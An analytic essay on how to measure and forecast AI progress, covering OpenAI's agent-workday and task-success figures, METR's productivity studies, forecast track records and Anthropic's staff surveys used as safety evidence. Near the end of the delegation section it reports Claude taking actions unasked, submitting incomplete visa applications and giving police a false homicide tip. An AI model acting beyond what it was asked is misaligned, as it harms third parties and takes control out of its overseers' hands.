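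Outside checks have been limited. METR examined internal evidence at Anthropic in autumn 2026 and, according to The Rundown AI, judged that AI assistance likely explained most of the recent acceleration there. Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and METR says much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

### From running time to work done

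OpenAI's post *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) reports that in mid-August the company's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, total agent running time was less than total human working time.

An agent-workday is eight hours of one agent running. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that 3.1 agent-workdays come to 24.8 agent-hours for each human workday. That is about what one agent would log by running day and night. The total includes subagents, which other agents start. An agent that runs all night on a mistaken idea adds as much to the total as one that makes a discovery, so the total does not show that AI did three times as much research as people. By October the figure was 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher, according to The Rundown AI.

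OpenAI also valued the computing its agents used at the prices it charges customers. By that measure, the median researcher used more than $600 a day in mid-August. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives an October median of $2,400 a day, 62% more than in September. OpenAI said that a switch to more expensive models, and changes in how the models and their software behave, could explain some of the rise. These figures measure the cost of delegation, which can grow fast even if the benefit doesn't.

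A hypothetical question to 101 OpenAI staff came closer to measuring the benefit of agents. The median respondent would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep frontier agents for three months. If a team's output is proportional to its size, six people with agents are worth about ten without them, a value uplift of about 1.7x. METR's survey of technical workers found median answers between 1.4x and 2x. A researcher can thus run nearly six agent-workdays each day and still think agents add less than one extra person's worth of value.

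METR has also tried to estimate how much time AI saves, using 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of its technical staff produced in January 2026. It had OpenAI's GPT-5 estimate, from a compressed version of each transcript, how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the successful parts. METR divided that by the time the person had spent, estimated by counting the ten-minute windows in which they typed at least one message. The ratio ranged from about 1.5x to about 13x, depending on the person.

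METR treats these figures as a soft upper bound on how much more productive its staff became, partly because they leave out work done without AI. In METR's example, a researcher who codes for four hours at a saving of 4x and then spends four hours in meetings does 20 hours of work in an eight-hour day, an overall uplift of 2.5x. The transcripts also include work that nobody would otherwise have done. METR checked eight finished changes from one person and found that such work made up about 47% of the estimated time the changes would have taken without AI.

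GPT-5's time estimates may be too high as well. METR compared them with 34 estimates by its staff and found that they were usually within a factor of two or three, but mostly longer. When several staff estimated their own savings at the end of the day, all gave figures lower than those from their transcripts. In METR's 2025 trial, by contrast, developers' impressions were too favourable, so basing an estimate on logs does not by itself make it reliable. The calculation also omits time spent watching an agent without typing, which would inflate the estimated saving further.

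The person who saved the most time ran an average of 2.3 main agents at once, while the others averaged between 1.05 and 1.5. Running agents in parallel may therefore save time, but the extra tasks may be less valuable, and seven people are too few to separate the effect of parallel agents from one person's habits.

### How often delegated tasks succeed

OpenAI's September post also reported success rates. An AI classifier reviewed researchers' sessions with agents, judged whether each task had succeeded, and estimated how long it would have taken a person. OpenAI excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes. Success rates rose between January and July for most task lengths, but agents still needed a lot of steering. Over the last six months of that period, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours.

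OpenAI published a second post on 18 November, *The jagged frontier*, which counted only tasks that agents completed without human intervention. EconoTimes and The Rundown AI report the same results.

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents complete "46% of multi-hour research jobs". This is a share of the jobs that researchers chose to delegate, though a reader could easily take it for a share of everything researchers do.

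Results also varied by type of work. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded without help 79% of the time when monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time when writing code for running finished models. A researcher who mostly monitors training and one who mostly writes that code would have very different but accurate impressions of the same model in the same month.

Counting only unassisted successes makes agents look less useful than they are. In October, agents completed 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks without help. If people still intervened in more than half of the successful tasks of that length, agents succeeded on more than 70% overall, with or without help. This is only a rough estimate, because OpenAI changed its method between the two posts. Not every intervention rescues a failing agent. In Anthropic's data, 32% of interruptions supplied missing context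 or corrections, 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% happened because the user already had enough to carry on alone.

According to The Rundown AI, the researchers OpenAI interviewed relied on agents every day but criticised their research judgment and the amount of "AI slop". They credited people with the ideas OpenAI sampled from the development of GPT-6 Astra, but said OpenAI's Codex agent had helped produce key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra.

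### Why success can fall while models improve

OpenAI warned that its researchers may have changed what they assigned to agents, so its figures don't isolate changes in the models' ability. This selection problem affects every record of delegated work, and it can reverse a trend.

A team might delegate a mix of 80% easy tasks and 20% hard ones, with its agent succeeding on 90% of the easy tasks and 30% of the hard ones. A year later, the agent succeeds on 95% of the easy tasks and 60% of the hard ones, so the team now delegates 40% easy tasks and 60% hard ones.

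| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Success on easy tasks | 90% | 95% |
| Success on hard tasks | 30% | 60% |
| Share of tasks that are easy | 80% | 40% |
| Share of tasks that are hard | 20% | 60% |
| Overall success | 78% | 74% |

The overall rate for the first year is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30%, or 78%. For the second year it is 0.4 × 95% + 0.6 × 60%, or 74%. The overall rate in the team's log fell even though the agent got better at both kinds of task, a pattern statisticians call Simpson's paradox.

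The agent's improvement shows up when the mix of tasks is held constant. With the first-year mix in both years, overall success would have risen from 78% to 88%. With the second-year mix in both years, it would have risen from 54% to 74%. The improvement is 10 or 20 points, depending on the mix. The first-year mix is useful for measuring how much better the agent does the old work, and the second-year mix for measuring how much the new work depends on the new model.

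Grouping tasks by length, as OpenAI does, is a way to hold the mix of tasks constant. If researchers delegated more long tasks in October than in March, that can't lower the success rate within the two-to-four-hour group. But tasks of the same length can differ greatly in difficulty for an agent, and the mix of easy and hard tasks within a group can still change.

OpenAI's own figures show how much a change in the mix of tasks could matter. Agents succeeded at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of tasks involving code for running models. If researchers had delegated only the code tasks in the spring, and monitoring had then grown to 39% of all tasks, the overall success rate would have risen from 25% to 46% without any improvement in the agents (0.39 × 79% + 0.61 × 25%). This is nearly the whole rise that OpenAI reported for tasks of two to four hours. The example is extreme, and the two success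 rates are not specific to tasks of that length, but the September post did report that monitoring was one of the uses that had grown most since January.

Researchers who trust agents more may equally have handed over vaguer or more original two-hour tasks, in which case the models improved by more than the figures suggest. Better models probably account for most of the rise, since success doubled in one group and nearly tripled in the other, and METR's measurements rose steeply over the same months, but the published figures don't show exactly how much.

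Grouping tasks more finely, by type of work as well as length, would reduce the uncertainty, but an AI classifier assigns the lengths, so changing the classifier could still move tasks from one group to another. Finer groups also can't show how agents would do on tasks that nobody gives them. METR says its own transcripts have this limitation, since people mostly use AI where they expect it to succeed.

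A company can compare models more fairly by saving a sample of old tasks, including some that staff did by hand, and giving them to each new model. This keeps the tasks constant, as a benchmark does, but uses real work. The company would have to restore the files and data as they were at the time and remove the finished solution from anywhere the agent could find it. It could also assign a few tasks to agents at random, which would show how they do on work that people would otherwise have kept for themselves.

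### How far the records lag behind the trend

Ramez Naam drew a much bolder conclusion from OpenAI's November figures and similar ones Google had published about its own staff. He argues that benchmarks are biased towards clearly defined tasks because software has to be able to score them, while real work is messier. He thinks forecasters who extrapolated from benchmarks did their best without real-world data, but should change their minds now that it exists.

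For the same models at 80% success, he found that the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's own figure and 41 times Google's. For *AI 2027*, a well-known 2025 scenario of rapid AI progress, the factors were 111 and 114. In another comparison, he puts the best models' extrapolated horizon on 1 September at 26.7 hours, meaning they should reliably do more than three working days' work. That is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, which makes those figures about 12 and 9 minutes.

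The first of Naam's three objections is that the index he used may not be the best measure. He got his long horizons by converting models' scores on Epoch AI's general index into time horizons, not from METR's measurements. The 27 hours in METR's own update, by Kinniment and colleagues, is a 50% horizon. If the newest models' 50% horizon is six to 14 times their 80% horizon, the range for models from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6, then their 80% horizon is about 2 to 4.5 hours, or 10 to 22 times OpenAI's 12 minutes. That gap is much smaller than Naam's factor of 133 and somewhat smaller than his 33, but it is still large.

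Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google, but a lead large enough to explain a factor of 33 is very unlikely. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, Anthropic would have to be 18 months ahead, but its best model and OpenAI's are the top two on Epoch's index. Naam used little data from Anthropic because it hasn't published figures as detailed as OpenAI's, and he called its redactions to METR's report irresponsible.

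The strongest objection concerns impossible tasks. No agent can do some of what researchers ask for, because the idea is wrong, a file is missing or the request is too vague. Benchmark designers try to remove such tasks. Impossible tasks greatly shorten an 80% horizon, for example that of a hypothetical model with a 50% horizon of eight hours (with k set to 1 in METR's formula).

| Share of tasks that are impossible | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
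|---|---|---|
| None | 8 h | 2 h |
| 15% | 5 h 36 min | 30 min |
| 18% | 5 h 7 min | 12 min |
| 20% | 4 h 48 min | None |

If 18% of tasks are impossible, the model's 80% horizon falls by 90%, from 2 hours to 12 minutes, even though its capability hasn't changed. If 20% are impossible, no task is short enough for the model to succeed 80% of the time. The 50% horizon falls by only about a third.

Naam could fairly reply that this makes little difference to an employer. A person given an impossible request asks what was meant, finds the missing file or proposes something else, and an agent that can't do the same is less useful. But then a short 80% horizon reflects how people write requests as well as what models can do, so it is a poor basis for estimating how fast models are improving.

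The 50% horizon is a fairer comparison, and OpenAI's November figures allow a rough estimate of it. The estimate assumes typical task lengths of 2 hours 50 minutes and 5 hours 40 minutes in the two groups and fits METR's curve through their success rates.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 min | 2 h 13 min |
| 80% horizon | 13 min | 16 min |

The October figure for 80% success is close to the 12 minutes implied by Naam's ratios, but it is the less reliable row because it extends the curve far below two hours, where these data stop. METR's 27 hours at 50% success is about 12 times OpenAI's figure, a lag of about 13 months at the current doubling time.

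Differences between the two measures could explain part of that lag. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes skilled people who are new to the code. If OpenAI's classifier estimated times for a researcher who already knows the code, and a newcomer would need three times as long, the factor of 12 would shrink to 4. OpenAI also counted a task as unsuccessful if a person stepped in, even if the agent would have finished alone.

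Naam also claims that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predict. The rough estimate likewise shows little growth at 80% between March and October. At 50%, however, the horizon grew 2.6-fold in those seven months, doubling about every five months. That is slower than METR's current doubling time of 3.6 months but faster than the seven months of its original trend. The records therefore show almost no growth or rapid growth, depending on the success rate chosen. OpenAI's warning that its researchers may have been delegating different work by October applies to both estimates.

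## Using impressions and delegation in forecasts

OpenAI's records are about a year behind METR's trend, and users' impressions are ahead of it in some months and behind it in others. A forecaster has to decide how much weight to give each. The forecasts people made for 2025 and 2026 are the best evidence for that decision.

### Eighteen months of forecasts

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, October 2026) reviewed 18 months of AI forecasts, including Benjamin Todd's own. It found that the general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. Todd thinks a forecaster would have been fairly accurate by allowing six to 18 months for what company leaders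 promised in six.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) score, end of 2026 | Todd: 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (programming) score, end of 2026 | Todd: 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | Most forecasters: 3 h. Todd: 6 h | 3 h by April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | Most forecasters: 4% | 5.7% |
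| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Year in which AI solves a famous open maths problem | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers: about 2054 | 2026 |

Todd's forecasts for both benchmarks were higher than most but still far too low. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, even the most bullish quarter of superforecasters on the same panel did not expect a score of at least 60% on LiveCodeBench Pro's hard questions until 2030. Former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt was one of the few who foresaw the progress in mathematics, and Gary Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

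Todd blames himself for two mistakes. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so he often put his forecasts halfway between that trend and the older one. He also hadn't fully appreciated that going from 2% to 4% is as big a step on a logarithmic curve as going from 10% to 20%. He follows AI for a living but still showed exponential-growth bias here.

These misses are less damning than their number suggests, because they largely share one cause. Forecasters who expected a return to the slower trend were wrong on most of the questions at once, and they would have looked right on all of those questions if growth had slowed in 2025. Todd also chose which forecasts to score. Most forecasters, including Todd, were right to be cautious about one important subject. They expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and there have been none.

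Expertise may not help much either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that, in a large tournament, superforecasters and domain experts were almost equally accurate on short-run questions. Both groups easily beat educated members of the public, but neither beat simple algorithms. A forecaster with a strong feeling about AI should therefore write down what a simple rule predicts, then explain why the feeling justifies changing that prediction.

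In a January 2026 post in Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra forecast a 50% time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance of a figure below 15 hours and a 20% chance of one above about 40. She changed her mind a month later because Claude Opus 4.6 had solved, at least some of the time, 14 of the 19 METR software tasks that would take people more than eight hours. She then guessed that the time horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could measure it (Planned Obsolescence, 2026).

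She also argued that short tasks are hard to split between people, but a project of many months is often a series of smaller tasks. An agent that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might therefore keep working on projects of almost any size, and its measured horizon would rise sharply.

So far the January forecast looks better than the correction. METR's longest figure in November was 27 hours, which would reach about 35 hours by 31 December at a doubling time of 3.6 months. That is inside her original range and about a third of her revised guess. The comparison is loose, because METR changed its tasks and the correction concerned tasks like the old ones. But she based her revision on one model whose confidence interval, in the figures she gave, ran from 5 to 66 hours, and forecasters, like users, can overreact to a striking release.

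### Where the forecasts were too high

Some forecasts for 2025 were too high and others too low. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scores the forecasts of 421 people, mostly junior AI professionals who expected fast progress. Their median forecast was almost exact for FrontierMath (40%, against an actual score of 40.7%), much too low for Cybench, a set of hacking tasks (62% against 82%), and too high for SWE-Bench Verified (88% against 80.9%). Some had correctly argued that companies tune their models for SWE-Bench Verified and that scores climb quickly through the middle of the range, but this led them to forecast scores near the benchmark's ceiling, and the actual score was lower.

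*AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario of rapid progress, missed the same benchmark by more. It predicted 85% by mid-2025, and the best score was 74.5%. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) put progress on the scenario's quantitative measures at about 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate Lifland and Kokotajlo have since raised to between 70% and 90%. One of the least accurate predictions was how much AI would speed up AI research, which the scenario overestimated even for its starting point in early 2025. A critic at Second Thoughts pointed out that this speedup had reached only 17% of the predicted level, and that the 65% figure rested mainly on measures such as benchmark scores and data-centre construction. One of the scenario's authors replied, also correctly, that AI companies' revenue had since overtaken the prediction.

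Bold public predictions have done worse. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 of them and had settled five by September. Only one came true, that AI would win a gold medal at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. AI did not make radiologists obsolete, write 90% of code on schedule, become smarter than any human by the end of 2025, or join the workforce as agents that year. The tracker collects the most prominent predictions, so its results don't show how accurate forecasts are in general. *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (Bolt, 2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, the neural-network pioneer who made the radiology forecast, has admitted he was wrong. His mistake was to assume that AI able to read scans could do a radiologist's whole job.

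People with hands-on experience were right about agents in 2025. Andrej Karpathy's preference for autocomplete that October was a better guide to the year than the promise that agents would join the workforce, but it would have been a very poor forecast of his own habits in 2026. Dean Valentine's complaint about security testing also became outdated. Both men accurately described what the models could do for them at the time, but their experience was not enough to predict what the next models would do.

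### How far one report should move a forecast

Forecasters can use Bayes' rule to weigh such testimony. Suppose a forecaster is 75% sure that models' time horizons have doubled over some period, and the only alternative is that they stayed flat. A colleague says she has noticed no change. The forecaster should ask how likely she was to say so in each case. As an illustration, assume that 70% of users would report no change if time horizons had doubled, because their tasks are too easy or too hard to show it, and that 90% would if time horizons had stayed flat.

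The calculation is simplest in odds. A belief of 75% is odds of 3 to 1, and the report multiplies them by the ratio of the two percentages:

3 × (0.70 / 0.90) = 2.33

Odds of 2.33 to 1 are a probability of 70%. One report of no change should therefore shift the forecaster by five points.

Multiplying in ten such reports gives odds of 3 × (0.70 / 0.90)^10, or 0.24, a probability of about 20%. This assumes that the ten people formed their opinions separately, but they may have read the same viral post, used the same faulty version of a coding tool, or compared the new model with the same recent rival. Survey statisticians correct for this by reducing the sample size from n to n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where ρ measures how alike the answers are. If ρ is 0.5, ten reports count as 1.8, and the probability falls only to about 66%.

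How the reports reached the forecaster also matters. Many millions of people use AI, so anyone who opens a thread titled "Has AI stalled?" will find ten complaints whether or not AI has stalled. The ratio is then 1, and the belief should stay at 75%.

Asking ten randomly chosen users is much more informative. Suppose seven report no change and three report a clear improvement. If each user has a 30% chance of reporting improvement when capability has doubled and a 10% chance when it hasn't, prior odds of 3 to 1 in favor of doubling become 3 × (0.70 / 0.90)^7 × 3^3, or about 14 to 1. The forecaster should now be 93% sure that capability doubled, even though most of the sample noticed no change.

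The ratio depends on who is speaking. The following figures are also invented, and each row shows how one report of no change affects a belief of 75%.

| Who reports no change | Chance of saying so if capability doubled | Chance if it was flat | New belief in growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casual user | 70% | 90% | 70% |
| User on a free plan that still runs the old model | 95% | 95% | 75% |
| Developer who reruns the same 50 difficult tasks on each new model | 20% | 85% | 41% |

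The developer's report moves the forecast about seven times as far as the casual user's. Valentine, with his private benchmark, was closer to the developer, though his tests covered only one difficult job. Nobody seems to have measured the real percentages. A polling company could estimate them by asking a panel the same question after several releases, some that raised benchmark scores a lot and some that hardly did.

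The same test applies to enthusiastic reports. The programmers who experimented with the models over the holidays in December 2025 would probably have reported a leap whether the models had improved that month or over the previous six. Their posts were therefore good evidence that the models had improved since they last tried them, but poor evidence of when.

### What delegation predicts

Delegation usually lags behind capability, because people must first come to trust a model, companies must build tools around it, and managers must approve its use. Forecasters can use this lag to estimate when people will delegate longer tasks. A rough fit to OpenAI's figures suggests that in October 2026, agents working without help completed tasks of about 2 hours 13 minutes half the time, compared with METR's figure of 27 hours. If the lag stays at 13 months, OpenAI's researchers will be able to hand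 over 27-hour tasks at the same success rate around November 2027. If the length of task they can hand over instead keeps doubling every five months, as it did between March and October, they will get there around April 2028. Other companies will probably wait longer, since few have staff as keen or models as new. Both dates also have all the weaknesses of the records behind them, including the changing mix of tasks.

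For questions about the economy, delegation is a better guide than benchmarks. The forecasters in Epoch's survey were roughly right about benchmark scores in 2025, but they expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of the year, and it was $30.4 billion. Cotra, who came third out of the 421 forecasters, predicted $17 billion even though she was too optimistic about almost every benchmark.

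Revenue measures delegation only indirectly, since it also depends on prices, the computing power companies have available to sell, and their accounting methods. In October, AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) relayed a report that OpenAI's revenue was $20 billion below earlier projections.

People can also delegate more to a model than they should. The same month, Anthropic published a report on actions Claude had taken unasked in tests and internal use. Claude had submitted incomplete visa applications through a US government website and given Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. Anthropic responded by cutting its internal tests off from the live internet.

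Whether people delegate less or more to AI than its capabilities justify depends mostly on who suffers the consequences of a failure. A programmer who loses an afternoon to an agent's mistakes will be cautious next time, but a worker whose mistakes surface months later in another department doesn't get that lesson. If delegation rises sharply where other people deal with the mistakes, forecasters shouldn't infer that the models have become reliable there.

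Delegation also doesn't measure productivity. Ars Technica described a study in October that found coding agents increase the amount of code but not the amount of finished software, because people have to review all the code, which cancels out the gain.

### The dispute over trends and use

On 10 November 2026, the AI Futures Project published its most aggressive forecast in some time. METR had estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From METR's assessment, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, infer that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast, which is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. They now all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. By this they mean AI so good that a company would rather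 rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI.

They estimated this date in several ways. Extending the recent rate of progress in research judgment gives the second half of 2027. Extending Anthropic's figures on the share of its research that is led by AI gives late 2027, and extending staff's own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work gives mid-2028. Their full model, restricted to the runs that match METR's estimate, gives a median of February 2027.

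Much of the extrapolators' evidence comes from use, so this is not simply a case of measurement against experience. The speed uplifts are impressions, and the Anthropic figures are records of delegation. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had already said in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that they preferred uplift to time horizons, because nobody knows which time horizon would correspond to full automation. In their simplest model, uplift minus one, which is the gain over working without AI, grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was currently 2x, that the gain doubled every five months, and that at 20x a company would sooner fire its human programmers than give up AI for coding. The gain therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months from August 2026.

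Changing only the present uplift changes the date a great deal.

| Present uplift in coding | Source of the figure | Date at which uplift reaches 20x |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04x | Low end of METR's late-2025 trial, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly a lower bound | Spring 2030 |
| 2x | Kokotajlo's estimate | May 2028 |
| 4x | Survey of Anthropic staff, April 2026 | September 2027 |

The gap between the trial and the staff survey amounts to about two and a half years. The August paper accepts that the staff probably overestimate, but argues that a constant bias would not change the growth rate. That holds if everybody exaggerates the gain by the same factor, but it is less certain when the gain is close to zero. The staff's answers rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. A 1.25x speedup is a time saving of 20%, which is what METR's developers believed they had gained in early 2025 while AI was slowing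 them down. If the staff's first answer contained a similar mistake, they had no real gain at that point from which to calculate a growth rate.

The evidence ratio shows another difficulty with the November update. Before METR's report, even the most aggressive version of the forecasters' model gave a probability of under 4% to a 1.7x acceleration by November. To get from 4% to even odds, METR would have to be 24 times as likely to report such a figure if it were true as if it were false. That is a high bar for an estimate whose range starts at 1.3x and whose best evidence Anthropic redacted. Someone who never fully trusted the model would start above 4% and need weaker evidence. The forecasters concluded that the model was wrong but couldn't say firmly why.

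On the same day, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) restated the main opposing view in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They regard advanced AI as transformative but think its effects will be limited more by how fast people and organisations change than by how fast capabilities improve. This view doesn't depend on users' disappointment. After the release of GPT-5, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) warned in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that anyone whom GPT-5 had nudged towards their view might have misunderstood it. Ramez Naam goes further and argues that forecasts should use records of real use instead of extrapolated benchmarks.

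Some economic evidence supports their critics. Slashdot's *AI Delivers 'Zero Financial Payoff' To Most Companies, Economist Says* (2026) quotes the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, who sees no financial return from AI outside the technology sector and no sign yet of faster productivity growth. But judged by the evidence ratio, this settles little, because both sides expected to see roughly this in 2026. Todd, who expects rapid progress, also predicted that most of the economy would carry on as normal for a while.

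The AI Futures Project and Narayanan (2026) disagree more about what comes next than about the present. The AI Futures Project forecasts events inside a few companies that build the models, use them first and can hand research over to them without anyone else's permission. Most of the obstacles that slow down a hospital or a bank are weaker there. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan accepts that self-improving AI could bring a discontinuity that his framework doesn't cover, but he denies that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. One can therefore expect very fast progress in AI research and slow change almost everywhere else. The record of the past 18 months fits that combination better than it fits the simplest version of either view.

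The extrapolators' forecast can be tested soon. If their restricted model is about right, the leading company should be progressing at far more than twice its historical rate by the middle of 2027. If it is still progressing at about twice that rate while agents do most of the work, something other than the AI models' ability is holding research back.

### Which signal answers which question

Much of the confusion comes from answering one forecasting question with evidence about another. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* gives an extreme example. It forecasts that, by the end of 2026, AI will complete half of certain easily checked software projects that take a person years or decades, while the tasks it completes 90% of the time will take a person more like hours or days.

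| Forecasting question | Signal that answers it best | Signal that misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Capability ceiling: what will the best models be able to do at least sometimes? | The measured trend at 50% success, plus individual successes that someone has checked | Reports that a model can't do something |
| Reliability: how often will a model succeed at a given kind of job? | Repeated runs on a fixed set of the user's own tasks, or the 80% time horizon if there are none | The 50% time horizon |
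| Adoption: how much work will people hand over? | Records of delegated work, and spending on AI, each extended at its own growth rate | Benchmark scores |
| Productivity: how much more will people get done? | Trials that assign AI at random, and counts of finished work | Felt speed, and the hours that agents run |

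## Using impressions and delegation in safety and policy decisions

A forecaster who trusts an impression too much can correct the forecast later, but a company or regulator that makes the same mistake may have given a dangerous model broad access to its systems by the time it notices. AI companies already use their staff's impressions as safety evidence, mainly to judge whether AI is taking over AI research. If AI does take over that research, each model could help build a better successor faster than people can check the work.

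### Sixteen people and a missing answer

In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The model scored too high on most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work for them to show how close it was to a dangerous level, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff.

Those staff estimated that the model made them between 30% and 700% more productive, with a median of 100% and a mean of 152%. Without the person who answered 700%, the mean would have been about 115%. A few months earlier, heavy users of the weaker Opus 4.5 had reported the same median and a higher mean. The two groups were different, so the surveys can't show whether the newer model helped more.

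METR reviewed the report and judged that it did not adequately support its conclusion. METR objected to the number of people surveyed, the coarse answer options and how Anthropic framed the questions, and cited its own research on how badly people judge their gains from AI. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

The miscount barely changes the statistical bound. If 16 people all say that a model can't do some job, up to 17% of all staff could still think that it can, at 95% confidence. With 15 people, the figure is 18%. But the missing answer might have been a "yes", and one "yes" can matter more than 15 "no" answers, because the first people to notice a new ability are probably the few who give the model their hardest work.

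METR also objected to the argument itself. Anthropic had asked whether AI could fully automate research, but AI could greatly speed up research, and so increase the danger, well before then.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, because it had its own test results for Opus 4.6 and nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key field of research. It would probably have disagreed on the report's evidence alone. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic relied substantially on non-public evidence, including the survey, internal research tests and its monitoring for signs of acceleration, so most readers could not have checked the conclusion themselves.

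### The 4x poll

In April 2026 Anthropic reported a larger survey about its next model, Claude Mythos Preview, in which about 130 staff typically said the model made them about four times as productive. This addressed METR's complaint about the number of participants. If the answers varied as much as in February, a sample of 16 people would estimate the average to within about 30% either way, and a sample of 130 to within about 9%. But a larger sample doesn't correct an error that people share, and the developers in METR's first trial had, on average, overestimated how much AI helped them.

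Anthropic wrote that it took the figure seriously, but that AI was well short of doubling its overall pace of progress. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, objected that nobody outside Anthropic could tell what "4x" meant. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, he proposed a strict reading. Anthropic would have to value its AI as much as having all its technical staff work four times as fast without AI, in meetings and thinking as well as in coding. This expresses value uplift as working speed. Greenblatt thought 4x in this sense was very unlikely and guessed about 1.55x. If he had believed the 4x figure, he would have cut his median forecast for the automation of coding from four years to 1.3.

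Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had given a much lower figure in a podcast that February. He estimated that coding models sped up the whole company's progress by 15% to 20%, up from about 5% six months before. That progress also depends on computing power, so his figure and the staff's don't strictly conflict.

Other critics explained how most employees could feel four times faster while the company gained much less. When one stage of a job speeds up, the next slowest stage limits the overall speed. People who have just received a new model also tend to think of the tasks it has transformed, and not yet of the tasks that now hold them up. Defenders of the figure replied that a company can move people and computing power to the new bottleneck, though perhaps not as fast as the models change.

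The sceptics underestimated what followed. Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, and METR's estimate in November of that year was far higher. The staff's figure may have been a poor measure of the company's pace, but it would also have been a mistake to divide it by a large factor and stop worrying.

### Counting code instead of asking people

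One way to avoid relying on opinions is to count what staff produce. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its engineers merged eight times as much code per day into the company's shared codebase as they had before AI tools. Anthropic warned that this was "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain".

Thomas Kwa of METR, first author of the paper that introduced time horizons, tried to work out what the eightfold rise implies about research. He used a standard economic formula:

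output = code^β × other work^(1−β)

β is the share of a researcher's time that went to coding before AI. If β is 0.5 and the researcher produces eight times as much code with no change in other work, output is multiplied by the square root of 8, or about 2.83.

The formula assumes that code and other work can partly replace each other, and Kwa checked what happens if that is wrong. If they can hardly replace each other, researchers shift their time to the other work, and an eightfold rise in code output would require AI to have made coding more than 20 times as fast. If they can easily replace each other, researchers spend most of their day coding, and a fivefold speedup is enough. The gain in research output is close to 2.8 in both cases. It falls to between 2.3 and 2.7 if AI speeds up unimportant code much more than important code.

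The value of β matters more. The simple formula gives 1.9x if researchers used to spend 30% of their time coding and 4.3x if they spent 70%. Kwa chose 50% because it was roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable.

The eightfold figure is also uncertain. In METR's first trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. If Anthropic's staff write 1.83 times as many lines for the same result, their real code output rose 4.4-fold and their research output about doubled. Some of the extra code is barely useful. Kwa's colleagues at METR, for example, have used AI to build a diagram of the dependencies between a project's tasks, which nobody would have made by hand. People may also write more code because it has become fun.

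Wordier AI code probably can't explain much of the rise in Anthropic's output per person after late 2025, because AI already wrote most of the company's code by then. Output per person was 2.5 times the old level in late 2025, 5.8 times in the next quarter and 8 times in the one after. Kwa estimates about 2.5x from coding agents alone, though others at METR disagree with him. His method is better than asking people how fast they feel, because it starts from something they did. But it can't establish what the code was worth. Anthropic could investigate that by examining a random sample of merged changes.

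### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic came closest to an outside check. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time METR staff worked inside the company between 12 August and 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use, and METR took no payment.

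The headline estimate of a doubled pace rests partly on a version of Epoch AI's index that Anthropic runs on its own models, including unreleased ones.

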